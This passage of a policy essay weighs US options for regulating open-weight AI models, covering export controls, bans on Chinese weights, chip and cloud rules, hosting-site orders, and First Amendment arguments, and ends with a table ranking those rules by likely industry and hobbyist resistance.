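| An open model stops an attack after closed ones refuse | Weaker case for a ban if the model is Chinese | Favours openness |
| A closed company suddenly cuts off its customers | Weaker case for a ban | Favours openness |
| Beijing stops its companies from publishing their best weights | A ban matters less | Favours American open models |

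The last event is a real possibility. The House committees note reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

A deadly attack using an American open-weight model would threaten the cause of open-weight advocates most, because Congress could not treat it as a problem with China. The threat would be greater if a suitable bill were ready. Many of the aviation-security measures that Congress adopted after 11 September 2001 had been under discussion since earlier attacks, such as the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. A "kill switch" bill that fails now could likewise return after a worse incident.

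Timing may protect the advocates for a while. Every pending bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to start again. If a disaster happened that month, the public could easily lose interest before a new law passed. A president, however, could act within days, as the Trump administration did against Fable 5.

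## Which rules could pass without the advocates' consent

The ability to block bills in Congress protects open-weight advocates only from rules that require a new law, and many possible rules do not.

Blocking a bill still helps open-weight advocates more than it helps most lobbies, because nobody can recall the weights that developers publish in the meantime. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro in early November. At that pace, Moonshot alone would release six or seven more models during a two-year delay to a licensing bill.

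Regulators also have an advantage, because they can act without restricting publication. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that weights are useless without chips, and that the most capable open-weight models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Officials can also pressure hosting sites, government suppliers and the largest developers.

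### Export controls on the weights themselves

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which technologies American companies need a licence to send abroad. Congress has exempted BIS from most of the usual requirements to consult the public before making a rule, and from most ordinary court review. Opponents of a BIS rule can argue that it exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution, but they have few other ways to stop it.

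BIS has so far not restricted open weights. Its January 2025 rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations but excluded those with widely available weights, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, so each strong open release would have exempted some closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and on 19 November 2026 BIS formally removed weights from its control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

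The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how broadly officials might apply the rules that remain. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, Khawam explains, so it turned both models off for everyone. They were offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026).

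Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the order's legal basis was doubtful. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the technology is "released". Fable's users send prompts and receive answers without seeing the weights. But the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that if BIS's reading is right, it could extend to many other cloud AI services.

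This objection would not help a developer that publishes weights, since handing them over probably is a release. It would rely instead on a provision that excludes published software from the export rules. But BIS can narrow that provision, and in 2020 it did so for ready-to-print gun files. BIS could make a similar exception for weights above a compute threshold, and so require a licence to release them openly, without a vote in Congress.

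Export controls would burden American publishers, and hobbyists would notice as soon as a model they wanted wasn't released. Just Security argues that the controls would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access, while doing little about misuse at home. They would also leave Moonshot free to publish. The administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in August 2025 that its policy is against such controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). That policy could still change, since few people expected the order against Fable either.

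Advocates could lose by blocking every bill. The FRONTIER Act would limit officials to the emergency orders it authorizes. Without it, officials can keep improvising with export law.

### A ban on Chinese weights

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. For Chinese models, officials have mostly discussed using the Entity List, a trade blacklist. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that listing Chinese laboratories would effectively block American access to their technology. But the list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it, so much of that effect would depend on cautious lawyers advising against downloads.

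A 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries fits better because it was designed for imports, and Chinese weights are imports. That design also makes it a poor basis for the action against Fable, according to Harvard Law Review. The Commerce Department used the order in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky, without penalising people who kept using their copies. The order's main weakness is that it relies on an emergency-powers law that protects "informational materials". Two federal courts cited that protection in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and Kimi's users could make the same argument about a file of weights.

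The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model running on an American company's own servers, one improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. The ban would be easy to evade if it covered none of these, but covering all of them would affect much of what hobbyists run.

Whether a ban would reduce the risk depends on which risk its supporters mean. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, arguing that China gives the weights away, sells the products around them and gains from the resulting dependency. If dependency is the danger, restricting the paid services would address it more directly than restricting downloads. A ban would do little to stop criminals, who could get the same files abroad.

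### Chips and cloud computing

BIS tightened its controls on chips in the same document that removed weights from the control list. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

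BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. The rule also requires licences for shipments to five more countries, including Thailand, where Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using restricted chips. It took effect the day it was published, so opponents could not delay it, though they can request changes in comments until January 2027.

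Data-centre operators and Nvidia bear most of the rule's cost. Hobbyists can still download whatever they like, although the next Kimi may arrive later or be weaker than it would have been. The rule might therefore slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but it cannot affect models already released. Smuggling will also weaken it. Gomes describes one network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

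The government could also require cloud companies to identify their customers. The Biden administration proposed this for foreign customers in 2024 but never finished the rule. Most hobbyists would not notice a rule that applied only to people renting a lot of computing power. But such a rule would also miss many attackers, since attacks using open-weight models can be very cheap.

Gomes would go further and build controls into chips so that they could record large training runs and limit unverified ones. Hobbyists might tolerate this in data centres, but in home graphics cards it would threaten the privacy that leads many of them to run local models.

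### Hosting sites, government suppliers and large developers

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges policymakers to concentrate on firms that provide access to models. Hugging Face is an obvious target, but Congress would probably have to pass a law before officials could order it to remove an American model for being dangerous. The company would have to screen uploads or respond to removal orders. The rule would stop only casual users, and hobbyists would notice the first time a popular model disappeared.

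Purchasing rules are easier to impose because the government has wide discretion over what it buys, and the costs would fall on contractors rather than hobbyists. In July, officials considered purchasing limits and security warnings as alternatives to a ban. Purchasing limits could protect government systems from a hidden flaw in a Chinese model, but they would not protect a hospital from a criminal using the same model.

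The administration can also put informal pressure on large developers. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that officials were deciding which organisations could use new closed models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The administration's voluntary testing framework leaves out American open-weight models for now, but people quoted in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) say these models might have to take part later if their abilities improve sharply.

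MacCarthy agrees with the industry that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that all developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Hobbyists would mind this only if it led a developer to delay or cancel a model's release, which is quite possible when anyone can remove the model's safeguards.

### Are weights speech?

If a rule restricted publication, open-weight developers could challenge it in court, where their small number would not matter. The Abundance Institute argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

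The argument comes from the encryption dispute of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the State Department refused him permission. An appeals court ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other judges have often cited it.

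Two later decisions do have legal force. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third extended this protection to a program that unlocked DVDs. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A court could likewise accept that model weights are speech and still uphold limits on publishing them.

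Rozenshtein thinks model weights should not count as speech at all. Programmers can read source code, but even an expert cannot read billions of weights, whose main use is to instruct a machine. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech.

One reply is that scientists do learn from weights, by using software to study what happens inside a model. Rozenshtein considers a similar argument about scientific data and answers that the main way people use weights is what matters. This answer is convincing when a company releases a chatbot, but less so when a researcher publishes a small model for others to study.

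Advocates can also argue that the First Amendment protects what models produce. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises the judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit, who was not persuaded that "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech and that protecting them would threaten safety laws. Rozenshtein accepts that people might have a right to use AI models, but most people already use them through closed services and don't need the weights.

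### What a licensing scheme would need

The courts have not settled whether model weights are speech, so *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme.

If a court treated weights as partly speech and partly machinery, as *Corley* treated computer code, the government would first need an important reason for the rule that was unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the rule could restrict no more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied a similar test in January 2025 when it upheld the law forcing TikTok's sale, and it largely accepted the government's security concerns. A rule limited to models that had shown dangerous abilities in tests would have a good chance of being upheld, but one covering every model above a compute threshold would be harder to defend because some of those models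 might be harmless.

Courts are stricter about licences to publish, because an official can silence someone just by taking too long. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that film censors must decide quickly, within a fixed time, that a judge must promptly review the decision, and that the government itself must go to court and prove its case. In the withdrawn Bernstein opinion, the court found that encryption licensing lacked these protections.

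Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to meeting this standard, because the government would have to go to court first. The Senate draft is more open to challenge because it leaves the company to sue. A fixed deadline would also matter commercially, since a 90-day review would have nearly doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind the best closed models.

Even milder rules could end up in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and they describe California as an early test.

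### Decisions in Brussels and Beijing

Europe and China can affect which models American advocates get, even though the advocates have no votes there. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The open-source exemption does not protect the most capable open-weight models from these powers.

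The Commission does not appear to have publicly used these powers against an open-weight model yet. A fine would worry Meta, which has a large European business, more than Moonshot. Developers can also avoid Europe. Since 2024 Meta's licences for its multimodal Llama models have granted no rights to people or companies based in the European Union, yet Americans could still download the models. European rules could make American releases safer if developers tested one version for everyone, but the rules are unlikely to stop those releases.

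China could do much more, since its companies make the best open-weight models. In July 2026 officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports, and companies would have to register before exporting them.

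According to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026), the draft covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, models with more than two trillion parameters, and models among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3.1 Pro is large enough to be covered. The draft would restrict the transfer of the models themselves but not online access to them, almost the reverse of what Washington did with Fable. It exempts technology already public through open source, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), so it would mainly affect new releases.

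So far, the Chinese government has not used this power to stop open releases. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission to release models openly. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights while the draft was still open for comment.

Webster concludes from earlier open releases that Chinese officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already monitors the internet closely. China also benefits from open releases, which win foreign users and help companies that lack the chips to serve everyone themselves.

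If Beijing stopped Chinese open-weight releases, American hobbyists would lose access to the best new models without any change in American law. If Washington stopped only American releases, users abroad would probably turn to Chinese models, as Just Security argues.

### Rules ranked by likely resistance

A rule should meet the least resistance if developers can still publish and home users notice no change, and the most if it takes away something people already use. The ranking below starts with the rule likely to meet the least resistance from companies and hobbyists combined, and assumes no recent disaster.

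| Rank | Rule | Main opponents | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosure and audits for the largest developers | A few large companies | Three states already have such laws, and release stays legal |
| 2 | Limits on government use of Chinese models | Start-ups with government customers | Private users keep their models |
| 3 | Controls on chips and foreign data centres | Nvidia, cloud companies | Rich opponents, but BIS can act without Congress and home users notice little |
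| 4 | Identity checks for large cloud customers | Cloud companies, privacy groups | Most hobbyists fall below any sensible threshold |
| 5 | Compulsory testing, without a veto | Companies and laboratories that publish weights | Raises costs and may delay releases |
| 6 | Screening or removal orders for hosting sites | Hugging Face, hobbyists | Users see models disappear, though the company might compromise |
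| 7 | Liability for modified versions | All publishers of weights, many start-ups | Developers cannot control the behaviour they would pay for |
| 8 | A general ban on Chinese weights | Start-ups, Nvidia, hobbyists | Removes the best open models; a milder threat drew more than 270 companies into opposition |
| 9 | A government licence for open release | Nearly the whole constituency | Threatens every future model, and invites a First Amendment challenge |
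| 10 | Limits on running models at home | The whole constituency, and probably many libertarians | Takes away something people already have, and would be very hard to enforce |

The order in the middle of the list is uncertain. Liability would move up if it applied only to developers that had ignored a known danger. A ban on Chinese weights would also move up if an American company published an equally good model. Licensing would probably stay near the bottom even if it covered only models too large for a home computer, because hobbyists rely on large models to make the smaller ones they run.

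The first two rules would do little to stop anyone from misusing a downloaded model. Chip controls are the most useful of the easier options because they can slow the development of dangerous models before they can be published. But they work mainly against China. An American company with enough chips could still publish a dangerous model. Of the rules listed, only licensing and, if the penalties were high enough, liability could directly prevent that.
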